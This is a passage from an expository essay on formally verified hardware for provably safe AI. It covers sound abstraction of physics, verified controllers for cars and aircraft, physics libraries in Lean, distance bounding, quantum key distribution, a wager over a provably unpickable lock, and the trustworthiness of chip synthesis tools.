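The critic's better objection was that the right equations don't help if nobody can solve them for anything larger than a few particles. He argued that if turbulence or some observation in a factory contradicted the Standard Model, physicists wouldn't notice, because they can't calculate what the model predicts in such cases.

A commenter who had worked on computer simulations of molecules defended Omohundro. He agreed that nobody can simulate a transistor directly from the Standard Model, but said physicists know how that theory reduces to ordinary quantum mechanics, then to chemistry, and then to the mechanics of fluids and solids. Each step loses accuracy, but physicists know what they leave out and can put it back to check. For example, nobody has included the gravitational pull between water molecules in a calculation of water's freezing point, because everyone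 knows the pull is far too small to matter.

The critic replied that the steps don't connect so neatly. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they usually rely on measurements at the level they care about. He said that a highly educated person who had never seen ice, given only quantum field theory and asked how water freezes under pressure, would have no idea that there are several kinds of ice, such as ice VII.

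In the end the two sides were closer than they sounded:

- The simulation expert narrowed his claim. He meant that a magical computer with unlimited power, running the Standard Model with no approximations, would get the freezing point right. On whether any of this rescues formal verification, he said he probably agreed with the critic. Another commenter, who also defended Carroll, thought Carroll's claim was irrelevant to the limits of formal verification.
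- The critic granted that quantum field theory rules out a huge number of things and supports many correct predictions.
- Omohundro granted that physics isn't finished. He also named two steps that physicists can't yet derive in general: how definite measurement results come out of quantum equations, and the assumption that colliding gas molecules have unrelated velocities, which underlies the theory of heat. He would add both as axioms. He called this risky, because a powerful adversary might control matter finely enough to make them false, though he thought it unlikely.

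Physicists have had the same argument. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) argues that large-scale behaviour follows from the lower level, but allows that some constants in the higher-level theory may come from data. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) disputes that everything follows from the bottom up, and quotes a remark that even when scientists know the underlying theory, they often have to build a model as if they didn't. On either view, a usable proof about a valve will contain measured numbers.

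So Carroll's claim means the synthesizer's owner needn't worry that someone will open the valve with an undiscovered force, but it doesn't prove that the valve stays shut.

Omohundro suggested that engineers could start at a higher level than physics, by writing the design rules for a bridge in Lean and proving that a particular design follows them. Then anyone could check the design without trusting the designer. The critic answered that he could easily build a bridge that obeyed every modern rule and still collapsed, if he wanted it to. Design rules assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants to base proofs on the laws of physics instead of on design rules.

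### When a simpler model is safe to use

Nobody can write a proof about a valve in terms of quarks, so the proof has to use a simpler description. Conclusions about it carry over to the detailed one if it is a sound abstraction, and the exact condition for that, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

which one reads from left to right. Here f is the detailed law of motion, which takes each detailed state x to a probability distribution over the next one. The relation a lists the simplified states that describe x. And g is the simplified model's own law of motion. The symbol ⪯ means roughly "is covered by". In words, if one lets the detailed system take a step and then simplifies the result, one must get something that the simplified model would also have allowed after simplifying first.

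Without the probabilities, f(x) is the set of states that can follow x, and the condition becomes

a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)) for every detailed state x.

For example, the voltage on the wire that controls the synthesizer's valve might drift by up to 0.05 volts per clock tick, while the simplified model has only three states: low (below 1.0 volt), middle (1.0 to 2.0) and high (above 2.0). The valve is certain to stay closed only in the low state. A wire at 0.97 volts is low, but at the next tick it may be at 1.02, which is middle. A model in which low is always followed by low therefore violates the condition, and a proof in that model that the valve stays closed does not apply to the real wire.

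The engineer can make the model sound by letting either low or middle follow low, but the verifier can then no longer prove that the valve stays closed. A better fix is to change the circuit so that the controller pulls the wire back to 0.2 volts at every tick. Drift then takes the voltage no higher than 0.25, so a model that starts in that range can correctly include the rule that low follows low.

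If the condition holds for every step, it holds for runs of any length, as refinement between the layers of a chip does. A world model that meets the condition relative to fundamental physics is at Level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest building such models from modules, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and so on. But f is also a set of equations, so the condition relates two descriptions, and Cohn's caution about Viper also applies.

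### From the equations to one valve

Even if the laws of physics are sound, a theorem about them does not by itself establish a claim about one particular valve, because of errors between levels, the valve's makeup, and noise.

Tegmark and Omohundro asked for bounds on approximation error and also want to formalize the whole hierarchy of approximations that physicists use. The simulation expert's own evidence shows how hard that will be. Transistors depend on a semiconductor's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron inside the material. For decades, the standard way to calculate it from first principles always gave answers that were too small, and for silicon it gives roughly half of the measured 1.1 electronvolts. He took this as a sign of his field's honesty, since nobody was adjusting the results to match experiments, and he believed that newer methods, which take more computation,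 do better. But a sound abstraction needs a guaranteed range that contains the true value. A method known to underestimate that value doesn't provide one, and chip designers use measurements instead.

The choice of level of description is also a judgement. One commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the power would stay on in the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. He wrote that the proof is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and that the aim is to put accurate bounds on the probability of failure and limit the damage.

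In some systems, small errors also grow. A one-micrometre error that doubles every second reaches a metre in 20 seconds. The spring proof avoids this problem because it uses a quantity that never changes, so designers who want proofs should look for mechanisms with such quantities and avoid chaotic mechanisms.

An object's makeup and starting state, which physicists call its initial conditions, don't follow from the laws of physics. Suppose the supplier sent a softer spring, with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre instead of 100. The law of motion still holds, and if nobody interferes, the mass still never passes 0.1 m. But after an attacker adds 0.5 joules, the bound is √(2 × 0.625/25), or about 0.22 m, instead of 0.14 m. A door that unlocks at 0.2 m would have been safe with the specified spring but isn't with this one. If an attacker might swap the spring, measuring it once before installation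 isn't enough.

Because of noise, a proof can show only that an error is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. Heat makes the electrons in a wire move randomly, so its voltage fluctuates. On a component that stores charge with a capacitance of one femtofarad, which is realistic for a chip, the typical fluctuation at room temperature is about 2 millivolts. If an error occurs whenever the fluctuation exceeds 12 millivolts, and the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per reading. A chip that takes a billion independent readings a second would then make an error about once a second. Raising the margin modestly, to 30 millivolts, cuts the chance to about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ per reading, so nobody will ever see an error from this cause.

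That calculation covers errors caused by heat, not by an attacker. In August 2024, Omohundro announced in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* that he would write a document explaining how physics, engineering models and safety guarantees fit together. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied with much the same objection as Fetzer's, asking what a guarantee would guarantee if every model is somewhat wrong. He also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events, and preferred to plan for the worst case. An engineer can use both approaches in one proof, assigning probabilities to the random motion of electrons and assuming the worst attack within a stated limit.

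### Proofs about cars and aircraft

Engineers already prove things from equations of motion, though these equations are much less fundamental than quantum field theory. One of the main tools is KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its logic describes systems in which software makes decisions at certain moments and physical quantities change continuously in between. In a typical theorem, if some assumptions hold at the start, then a car will not have reached an obstacle after any possible run of the software and physics together.

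Imagine a car that travels at speed v toward an obstacle at distance d. Every T seconds, its controller decides whether to brake, which slows the car by at least b, or to allow acceleration of up to A. It may choose to accelerate only if

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) ≤ d

The first term is the distance the car needs to stop from its present speed. The second is the extra distance it would need if it accelerated until the next decision. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the car needs 40 + 2.8, or about 43 metres. KeYmaera X can prove that a controller obeying this rule never hits a stationary obstacle, and the proof covers all speeds, distances and positive values of A, b and T.

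Platzer and his colleague Stefan Mitsch also developed ModelPlex, a method that derives a run-time check from the proven model. The check compares sensor readings with what the model allows. As long as they agree, the safety theorem applies to that run of the actual car. If they disagree, a fallback takes over. This addresses Heitzig's worry directly, because the check can detect evidence that the model is wrong while the car is running.

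But the check can come too late. On ice, the same car might slow by only 1.5 metres per second each second and need 133 metres to stop. The check will detect that the car is slowing less than the model assumes only after the rule has let it get within 43 metres. The proof helps on an icy road only if somebody has chosen b for icy roads. The sensors also have to be accurate.

Aircraft are the best-known application. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to tell pilots when to climb or descend. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove at which positions and speeds a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart. They then compared the result with the advice given by the version under development and found cases where the two conflicted. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion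 who had read the paper pointed out that it covers only part of the problem and assumes the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Those assumptions are reasonable when both pilots want to land safely, but not when someone has tampered with an aircraft.

### Physics in Lean

In 2024, Omohundro said that many disciplines were beginning to write their basic models in proof languages such as Lean. By late 2026 this was clearly true of physics. The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith started Physlib, a community library of physics in Lean, and found an error in the published literature while formalizing a theory with two Higgs fields. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), which he co-wrote, discusses using formalization to discover, check and organize results. Other researchers have formalized chemical reactors and the foundations of control theory. *Towards a Formalised Framework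 for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) extends formalization to analog circuits, where voltages vary continuously, as they do on the valve wire.

*Lean4Physics* (2025) builds its library on units of measurement, on the grounds that physics, unlike mathematics, rests on empirical rules and lacks explicit definitions to start from. With units in place, Lean can reject a proof that adds metres to seconds, but it can't determine whether a spring's stiffness is 100 or 25.

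Translations into Lean can also lose the physics. *FormalScience* (2026), which uses AI agents to translate scientific statements under human supervision, lists several examples. One concerns an operator that counts units of vibration in quantum mechanics:

N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip)

The order of multiplication matters for the quantum versions of position q and momentum p, and in suitable units one product built from them equals ½(q² + p² − 1). The Lean version declared q and p to be ordinary complex numbers, for which the order doesn't matter, so the −1 disappeared. The theorem is true and the proof checker accepts it, but it is no longer about quantum mechanics. In another example, the formal version left out the integral that defines potential energy.

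For hardware, the useful part of this work is in the middle of the hierarchy. Engineers could soon have machine-checked libraries for circuits, springs and controllers, and AI can write much of them. Proofs at that level start from laws like Ohm's law and from measured values for the components. They do not derive a transistor's behavior from the Core Theory.

### Security that rests on a physical law

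Some security methods already use a law of physics as an axiom, and they show how much their guarantees depend on the other premises. The simplest is distance bounding, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in 1993. It could help with geofenced AI, in which chips run only in permitted places.

A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and replies, and the server measures the time t for the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed is c, so the distance is at most

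d ≤ c·t/2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, and light covers about 1,500 km in that time. If the server is in Frankfurt, the reply can't have come from Moscow, which is about 2,000 km away. The number the chip signs has to be random, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server also shouldn't subtract an allowance for the chip's signing time. If it allowed 2 milliseconds and an attacker had a much faster signing device, the attacker could be up to 300 km farther away than the server calculated.

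Timing a chip's replies is a much stronger way to check its location than satellite navigation, whose signals a nearby transmitter can imitate. An attacker can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the reply time sets only a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and internet routes are rarely straight, so a chip in Frankfurt's suburbs with a bad connection may reply too slowly to rule out Moscow.

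The calculation also locates the key, and it locates the chip only if the key is still inside the chip. If somebody extracts the key and copies it to a laptop in Frankfurt, the laptop will reply on time while the chip runs in another hemisphere. The speed of light is an extremely reliable axiom, but the conclusion about the chip also depends on the premise that nobody can extract the key.

Quantum key distribution, a more elaborate case, lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that an eavesdropper controls. In the original scheme, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes each bit in the polarization of a single photon, a particle of light, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also picks a setting at random for each photon. Afterwards the two compare settings in public and keep only the bits for which their settings matched.

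An eavesdropper who intercepts a photon has to guess which setting to measure it in. A wrong guess disturbs the photon, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow her to copy it first and try both settings. She guesses wrong half the time, and in half of those cases the receiver then gets the wrong bit, so a quarter of the kept bits disagree. If sender and receiver compare 100 of them, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Later proofs cover every eavesdropping strategy that quantum mechanics allows, even by someone with unlimited computing power, who could break ordinary public-key cryptography.

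The proofs assumed that the detectors behave like the ones in the model. In 2010, physicists from Norway and Germany showed that the detectors in two commercial systems didn't. By shining bright light into the detectors, they could control what the detectors registered and learn the key without causing the errors that should have revealed the attack. Quantum mechanics still held and the proofs contained no mistake, but the model left out how the detectors respond to bright light.

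Physicists reacted by looking for proofs that assume less. In 2012, researchers proposed a scheme that remains secure even if the eavesdropper operates the detectors. Ten years later, experiments demonstrated a version in which users needn't trust the inner workings of their quantum devices, because a statistical test on the results shows whether the devices are good enough. These schemes are slower and harder to build, and they still assume that the users' laboratories don't leak the finished key, which no law of physics guarantees.

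## A wager on a provably unpickable lock

A mechanical lock is a much cheaper way than a quantum key system to test whether engineers can write a physical model that includes everything an attacker could use. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Engineers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, verify existing designs, and use AI to generate new ones with a proof that mechanical picking can't open them.

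Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks advocates oversell formal verification, liked the idea. In the discussion below the essay, he called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and offered to bet against it.

### The terms

Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that somebody would pick it. He offered up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, explaining that he wasn't into betting and was arguing only that such projects should happen. Ben Goldhaber, who then ran FAR.Labs, a coworking space for AI safety researchers, accepted and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

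- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification doesn't show that mechanical picking can't open it, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. Three assorted prototypes don't count.
- If the lock does exist by then, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds.
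- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or no credible expert tries, each man gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are all secure against picking, though nobody has to make them all.
- The pickers can study the design in advance.
- Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, settles disputes. He expected to follow a majority vote of his colleagues, since he knew little about the field.

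Goldhaber asked why one lock wouldn't be enough, arguing that even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock people can make only once isn't practically usable, and that a picker might bend a part and need another copy.

Leaving aside the charity outcomes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning, p, satisfies 10,000p = 1,000(1 − p), which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. So he could accept the bet while thinking that he would probably lose. By April 2025, he put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical devices to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work.

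By July 2026, nobody in the discussion had reported a verified design, and the two men had not settled the bet. Hatfield-Dodds will win unless somebody produces a verified design and three copies before the first deadline, 31 December 2026.

### How a picker beats a million keys

Most front doors have pin-tumbler locks, in which a row of spring-loaded pins crosses the boundary between the fixed body and the cylinder that turns. Each pin is in two pieces. The right key lifts every pin just far enough for the gap between its pieces to line up with the boundary, so the cylinder can turn.

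A lock with six pins and ten possible heights for each has a million possible keys. A picker doesn't have to try them all, because the holes for the pins never line up perfectly. When she turns the cylinder gently, one pin jams before the others. She lifts it until she feels the cylinder give slightly, and then looks for the next pin that jams. Trying every height of every pin this way would take 60 steps.

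Suppose an engineer models this lock with perfectly aligned holes. In the model, all six pins jam at the same instant, so the cylinder doesn't move until all six heights are right. The engineer can prove that nobody can open the modeled lock one pin at a time. The theorem is false of practically every lock in the shops, because their holes are slightly misaligned.

### What the proof would need

A useful proof has to cover every lock the factory might make. Suppose that neighbouring key heights are 0.4 mm apart, that the factory makes pins and keys accurate to 0.05 mm, and that a pin lets the cylinder turn if its gap is within 0.12 mm of the boundary. The right key is off by at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 mm, so it always works. A key with one wrong height is off by at least 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30 mm at that pin, so it never works. But if wear can shift the gap by w millimetres, the wrong key may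 be off by only 0.30 − w. Once w reaches 0.18, the proof no longer rules out the wrong key, and somebody has to inspect old locks.

Geometry is the easy part. In the August 2024 issue of his newsletter, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty sketched how Goldhaber might win. Somebody would put enough physics into a proof language, build a library of mechanical parts on top of it, and then a toolkit for designing locks. A language model might propose a design. The theorem to prove would be roughly

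∀t: Opens(t) → t ∈ K

where t ranges over everything an attacker could do to the simulated lock, and K contains the ways of using the right key. (Dougherty's version has a single permitted motion in place of K, which would make the theorem false as soon as the owner turned her key a little more slowly.)

Dougherty thinks that the physics and the parts library are nearly all of the work, and that success there would make many other applications possible. He also sees the main risk there. If the builders choose the wrong level of physical detail at the start, they will have to discard most of the library, and each change to the lock's design will break most of the proof. Since he wrote, AI has made the second problem easier to deal with.

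Bump keys illustrate the first. An attacker files every cut on a key to its maximum depth, puts the key in the lock and taps it with a mallet. The blow passes through the lower pieces of the pins to the upper ones, which jump, and for an instant no pin stops the lock from turning. Omohundro notes that many residential front doors open this way, quickly and without skill. In a simulation where parts move only as fast as somebody pushes them, no pin jumps, so a proof could rule out bumping for a lock that is vulnerable to it. The model has to include the masses of the pins, the stiffness of the springs, impacts and friction, and friction changes with dirt and oil.

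### What counts as picking

The set K contains the definition of picking, and commenters soon found problems with it. One asked about a key-shaped device with electronically adjustable cuts and pressure sensors to feel the pins. Once it finds the right shape, it does exactly what the right key does, so the theorem permits it. Another wanted to settle in advance whether a custom device that opens the lock harmlessly, in a way no lockpicker would expect, counts as a pick. He was happy to exclude a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. A third replied that defining picking is a large part of the difficulty, so an arbiter should judge a definition after somebody has written it.

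For the most critical infrastructure, Omohundro would want a proof of security against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Such an agent can drill through brass, so a purely mechanical lock could never meet that standard. The bet is about a much weaker class of attackers, people who pick locks without breaking them.

Even that class is awkward because the bet requires only a thousand possible keys. An adjustable key that needs ten seconds per shape could try them all in under three hours, learning only whether each shape opened the lock. The definition could exclude trying every key, but a burglar could still do it. The terms let the designer use more keys than the minimum, and with a million keys the same search would take almost four months.

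Master keys cause a subtler failure. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, published a way to work out a building's master key using an ordinary key to one door. In a common master-keyed design, each pin has two gaps, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. If the two keys differ at all six pins, the lock accepts 2⁶ = 64 keys, although the locksmith intended only two. The tenant cuts a copy of her key with one height changed. If the copy opens her door, the new height belongs to the master key. She needs at most nine tries per pin, or 54 altogether, using only blanks and a file.

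The attacker never picks a lock. Every key that opened her own door was one the lock was built to accept, so a theorem that only accepted keys open the lock would be true even as she entered every office. Locksmiths complained to Blaze that they had already known about the method and had kept it secret for good reason. The bet follows the computer scientists in favoring disclosure. Hatfield-Dodds insisted on a published design because, if the design were secret, a failure to pick the lock would show only that nobody had found its weaknesses yet.

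A commenter with experience in cryptography had a similar worry about the whole of *Provably Safe AI*. Cryptographers regularly prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their formal definition of security, even after decades of work on both. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty lists mechanical engineering among the fields where he would expect an attacker to exploit the specification, and notes that Omohundro disagrees.

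### Separating the reader from the checker

To counter the adjustable key, Omohundro would physically separate the part of the lock that senses the key's shape from the part that checks whether it is correct. In today's locks the same pins do both, so anyone who can touch them can learn the correct shape. With the two separated, the part an attacker can reach would contain no information about the correct key.

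For example, the key could push six sliders to six positions. Turning the handle would close the keyhole and carry the sliders to the back of the lock, and they would touch the metal that tests them only once they got there. Someone with a pick could still move the sliders, but she couldn't feel them by the time the lock tested them.

One could state the requirement as a theorem. Write Felt(t, c) for everything the attacker can feel, see or hear from outside when she does t to a lock with code c. Then for any two codes c and c′, and any t that opens neither lock,

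Felt(t, c) = Felt(t, c′).

It resembles Athalye's requirement that a signing device's timing must not depend on its secret. If the handle stops slightly earlier when the first slider is wrong than when the fifth is, a picker can work through the sliders one at a time by feeling the handle. No factory can make the two stopping points exactly equal, so a proof about real locks would have to show that the difference is too small for the attacker's instruments to detect.

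The principle doesn't stop Blaze's tenant, who only needs to know whether the door opened. To stop her, the lock has to compare the whole key with two complete codes instead of checking each pin separately.

### A lock without a proof

Hobbyists have been building "unpickable" locks without formal methods. In 2026 the video maker Works By Design sent copies of one to several lockpickers, and Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* describes how one of them, Lock Noob, opened it. The lock draws the key inside before testing it, which keeps picks away from the pins. But the pins still press on the key, which then comes back out.

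Lock Noob opened the lock by impressioning. He inserted a blank brass key and gently tried to turn it, so that the pins left marks wherever there was too much metal. He filed down the marked places and tried again, repeating this for over an hour until the lock turned. Knowing the standard heights helped. Works By Design had added a plastic pin to prevent this attack, but it tore without stopping him. A quicker variant, with aluminium foil wrapped round a skeleton key, failed because the pins came in from the side and left no useful marks.

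Nobody had proved anything about this lock, so its defeat doesn't count against proofs, but it does show that a proof would have had to account for how the metal deforms. Many simulations treat metal parts as perfectly rigid. In such a model a pin can't dent a brass blank, so impressioning is impossible. A correct proof based on that model would not have protected the real lock from Lock Noob.

Some lock designers have tried something like Omohundro's separation. A Hackaday reader recalled an earlier lock by another video maker, Stuff Made Here, that copied the key's measurements to intermediate pins and tested those instead. When Stuff Made Here sent out an "unpickable" lock in 2020, the LockPickingLawyer found several easy ways in before he needed impressioning. If the reader meant the same lock, separation alone wasn't enough, and a proof covering the rest of the mechanism would have been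 useful.

### What the bet can show about chips

If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because nobody built the lock, that will be weak evidence that the lock is impossible. Goldhaber's $10,000 prize wouldn't pay an engineering team for long, and ARIA cancelled the planned call that might have funded something similar. It would be better evidence for Dickson's view that physical models would be harder to get than proofs, since AI became very good at writing proofs between 2024 and 2026 and that was not enough to produce a verified lock.

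If somebody instead built the lock and experts failed to open it, the bet would rest on failed attacks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider inadequate evidence of security against a superhuman attacker. Still, the result would show that engineers can model centimetre-sized metal parts well enough to stop skilled people with hand tools. A buyer can take a lock apart and measure it with a caliper, but she can't do that with the billions of transistors in a chip. The rules of the bet also exclude drills, whereas an attacker who owns a chip can take it to a laboratory.

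If an expert picked a verified lock, the most likely explanation would be a gap in the contact model or in the definition of picking. That would cast doubt on proofs about valves and motors. It would matter much less for a proof like Lee and Kang's, which relates two descriptions of a processor and doesn't involve friction.

Hatfield-Dodds offered a second bet, more closely related to chips, which nobody took. He predicted that no one would produce a formal library of machine learning methods with useful bounds on their behaviour, partly because GPUs can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds a long list affects the total. Omohundro replied that the number formats are precisely defined, so his enclosures would also work for this. Another commenter objected that for a large language model the enclosures would grow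 too wide to be useful. The commenter thought an adversary who controlled the order of the additions could steer the model into dangerous behaviour, and that people would have to assume nobody had that control.

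## Trusting the tools and factories that turn a design into a chip

Suppose engineers have proved that the synthesizer's controller never raises the voltage on the valve wire before the signature check succeeds. Like most hardware proofs, theirs is about the RTL, a text file that describes the circuit. Several programs and at least one factory then turn that file into silicon, and an error or deliberate tampering at any of these steps could change the design.

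### From registers to gates

Once a synthesis tool has worked out which gates the RTL needs, it simplifies them and maps them to cells, the ready-made gates that a particular factory or FPGA offers. *VeriLadder* (2026), a system for building collections of checked Verilog designs, uses the open-source tool Yosys for this step. It maps each design to a library of 45-nanometre cells and records the number of cells, their total area and how long a signal takes to cross the slowest path.

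Even when the tool works perfectly, it rewrites the design heavily. FPGAs build logic from lookup tables, small memories that store the output for every combination of inputs. A table with eight inputs has 256 entries, but many Xilinx FPGAs offer only six-input tables with 64 entries. *Yosys+nextpnr* (2019) describes how Yosys replaces the large table with four small ones and three switches that choose between them. After thousands of such replacements, nobody can tell by reading the netlist whether the design still keeps the valve shut.

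### Equivalence checking

Engineers therefore use a second program to compare the netlist with the RTL, which they call logical equivalence checking. Let r be 1 when a job asks for the valve to open, and let v be 1 when the signature check has succeeded. The RTL contains the line

open = r AND v

Chip makers usually build an AND from two gates. A NAND gate outputs the opposite of AND, and an inverter flips the result back. So the netlist contains

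n = r NAND v
open′ = NOT n

The checker joins the two descriptions into one formula,

d = open XOR open′

where XOR gives 1 exactly when its inputs differ. It then searches for values of r and v that make d equal to 1. There are only four combinations, and d is 0 for all of them, so the two gates do the job of the AND. If the synthesis tool had used a NOR gate by mistake, the search would have found r = 1 and v = 0, which opens the valve for a job with an invalid signature.

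A circuit with 64 inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and trying a billion a second would take 585 years. Checkers instead use SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true and can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. For circuits with memory, the checker pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and compares the logic that feeds them. If the logic matches, circuits that start out matching also match at every later tick, as in a refinement proof.

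This check removes most of the need to trust the synthesis tool, which could even be malicious, because a wrong netlist fails the comparison. But the checker is also a large program, and an error gets through if the synthesis tool makes it and the checker misses it. That is unlikely if the two programs fail independently. If they share code for reading Verilog, though, a bug in that code will make both misread the same line in the same way.

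Verilog is easy to misread. According to *Lutsig*, its current standard defines how to simulate a design but not how to synthesize one, so each tool maker decides that separately. The value X is a well-known example. In simulation it means "unknown", but designers also use it to tell the synthesis tool that they don't care about a value. Suppose the controller stores its state in two bits, with 00 for idle, 01 for checking and 10 for open, and the designer writes X for the valve output in the unused state 11. If the tool chooses 0 there, it needs two gates to compute the output. If it chooses 1, the output is just the first bit and needs no gates. An equivalence checker accepts both versions, but a physical disturbance that flips the first bit during checking opens the valve only in the version that uses that bit directly.

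How much the checker adds to the trusted computing base depends on how it is built. *FPGA Technology Mapping Using Sketch-Guided Program Synthesis* (2024) presents Lakeroad, a tool that runs four solvers in parallel and accepts the first answer. This is fast, but a bug in any of the four could let an error through. Lakeroad also compares the circuits over a fixed number of clock cycles, which is enough for a circuit whose inputs affect its output for only a few cycles, but not for one with a fault that appears only after a thousand. *Lutsig* also uses an outside solver, but a proof checker rebuilds the proof from the solver's output, so a solver bug can only make the check fail.

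### Bugs in synthesis tools

In 2020, Yann Herklotz and John Wickerson of Imperial College London published the results of testing four FPGA synthesis tools. Their program, Verismith, writes random but valid Verilog designs, runs a tool on each, and uses equivalence checking to compare the resulting netlist with the original design. When the two differ, Verismith shrinks the design to the few lines that cause the problem. The researchers tested Yosys, Intel's Quartus Prime, and Xilinx's Vivado and its predecessor, XST.

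Herklotz and Wickerson found that every tool they tested except Quartus Prime produced netlists that didn't match the design. Vivado and a development version of Yosys also crashed on valid input. They reported 11 bugs, and the developers had fixed six by the time their paper appeared.

Random Verilog is much stranger than what engineers write, so most customers would probably never run into these bugs. But an attacker can write strange code deliberately. A contractor who knows about an unreported bug could supply RTL that satisfies its specification but turns into a netlist that doesn't. Engineers also notice fewer tool bugs than they encounter, because they often blame their own designs for errors that the tool introduced, as *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) points out. Researchers are still looking for bugs with other methods,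 such as the altered test programs in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025).

A tool could also contain a deliberate back door, even if its published source code is clean. Ken Thompson, who co-created the operating system Unix, explained in 1984 how a compiler can insert a back door into a particular program and into every new copy of itself. *Building a Trustworthy Computing Platform* (Somlo, 2019) recommends a defence by David A. Wheeler that uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with both compilers. The two resulting programs differ as files but should behave identically, so when each compiles the same source again, the outputs should match bit for bit. A back door hidden in only one of the original compilers would make them differ. This method works for synthesis tools and equivalence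 checkers because they are software, but no such comparison exists for two chips from two factories.

### How far proofs have reached

Researchers can prove properties of the tools themselves instead of checking the synthesis tool's output each time. The proofs for the Silver processor, which runs programs from the verified CakeML compiler, end at its Verilog description. A generator wrote the Verilog from the design in the proof assistant and produced a new theorem each time, stating that the two behave the same. After that, Lööw and colleagues had to trust Vivado, including that it interprets Verilog as their formal model does. To make a mismatch less likely, they used only a simple part of the language whose meaning people agree on.

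In 2021, Erbsen and colleagues at MIT verified a light-bulb controller, with its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor all represented as one mathematical object in the proof assistant Coq. The controller responds to network messages while it runs, whereas Silver's programs read input loaded into memory beforehand. Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues say in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (2020) that their proof structure let them connect the parts without first deciding which devices would be attached. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem as covering "everything digital".

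But the processor was written in Kami, a hardware framework inside Coq that works at a higher level than Verilog. *Kami* (2017) introduced the framework with proofs about a family of multicore systems and automatic translation towards FPGAs. According to MIT PLV's Kami repository, that translation needs a program that prints designs in the language Bluespec, the Bluespec compiler and, for FPGAs, Vivado 2015.4. None of these has a correctness proof. A bug in the Bluespec compiler could make the light bulb fail even if Vivado worked perfectly.

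The successors closed parts of this gap. *The Essence of Bluespec* (Bourgeat, Pit-Claudel and colleagues, 2020) presented Kôika, a related language whose compiler to circuits has been proved correct. By contrast, the specification of the cryptographic server that Erbsen and colleagues built in 2024 includes the mathematics of elliptic curves, but the proof assumes that the processor is correct. They use the term "stack height" for the number of layers that a project proves as a whole, and a project can have a high stack without a proof of its processor.

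*Lutsig*, Andreas Lööw's verified Verilog compiler of 2021, compiles a step further down, to a netlist of the lookup tables, adders and registers found in a class of FPGAs. Lööw proved most of the compiler correct for every design it accepts. The last step uses an unproven program to choose the lookup tables and then proves each choice correct separately. His main example was a filter that averages the last four values of a signal, and he proved that the final netlist outputs that average.

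*Lutsig*, a Verilog compiler, needed 32 lookup tables for the filter, and Vivado needed 29. For a larger circuit generated from a six-line C program, *Lutsig* used 1,087 tables and Vivado 59. The compilation took about a minute. *Lutsig* accepted only a small part of Verilog and only single-module designs. It still relied on Vivado to place the tables on the chip, connect them and write the configuration file. Lööw expected that one could check those steps in the same way, by proving each result correct, but had not looked into it in detail.

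Verification of an older processor, the FM9001, came closer to the physical chip. In the early 1990s, researchers in Texas verified a gate-level description of the processor and translated it into the netlist format of LSI Logic, which manufactured the chip. But Lööw and colleagues note that the verified compilers built for the FM9001 were too simple for practical use.

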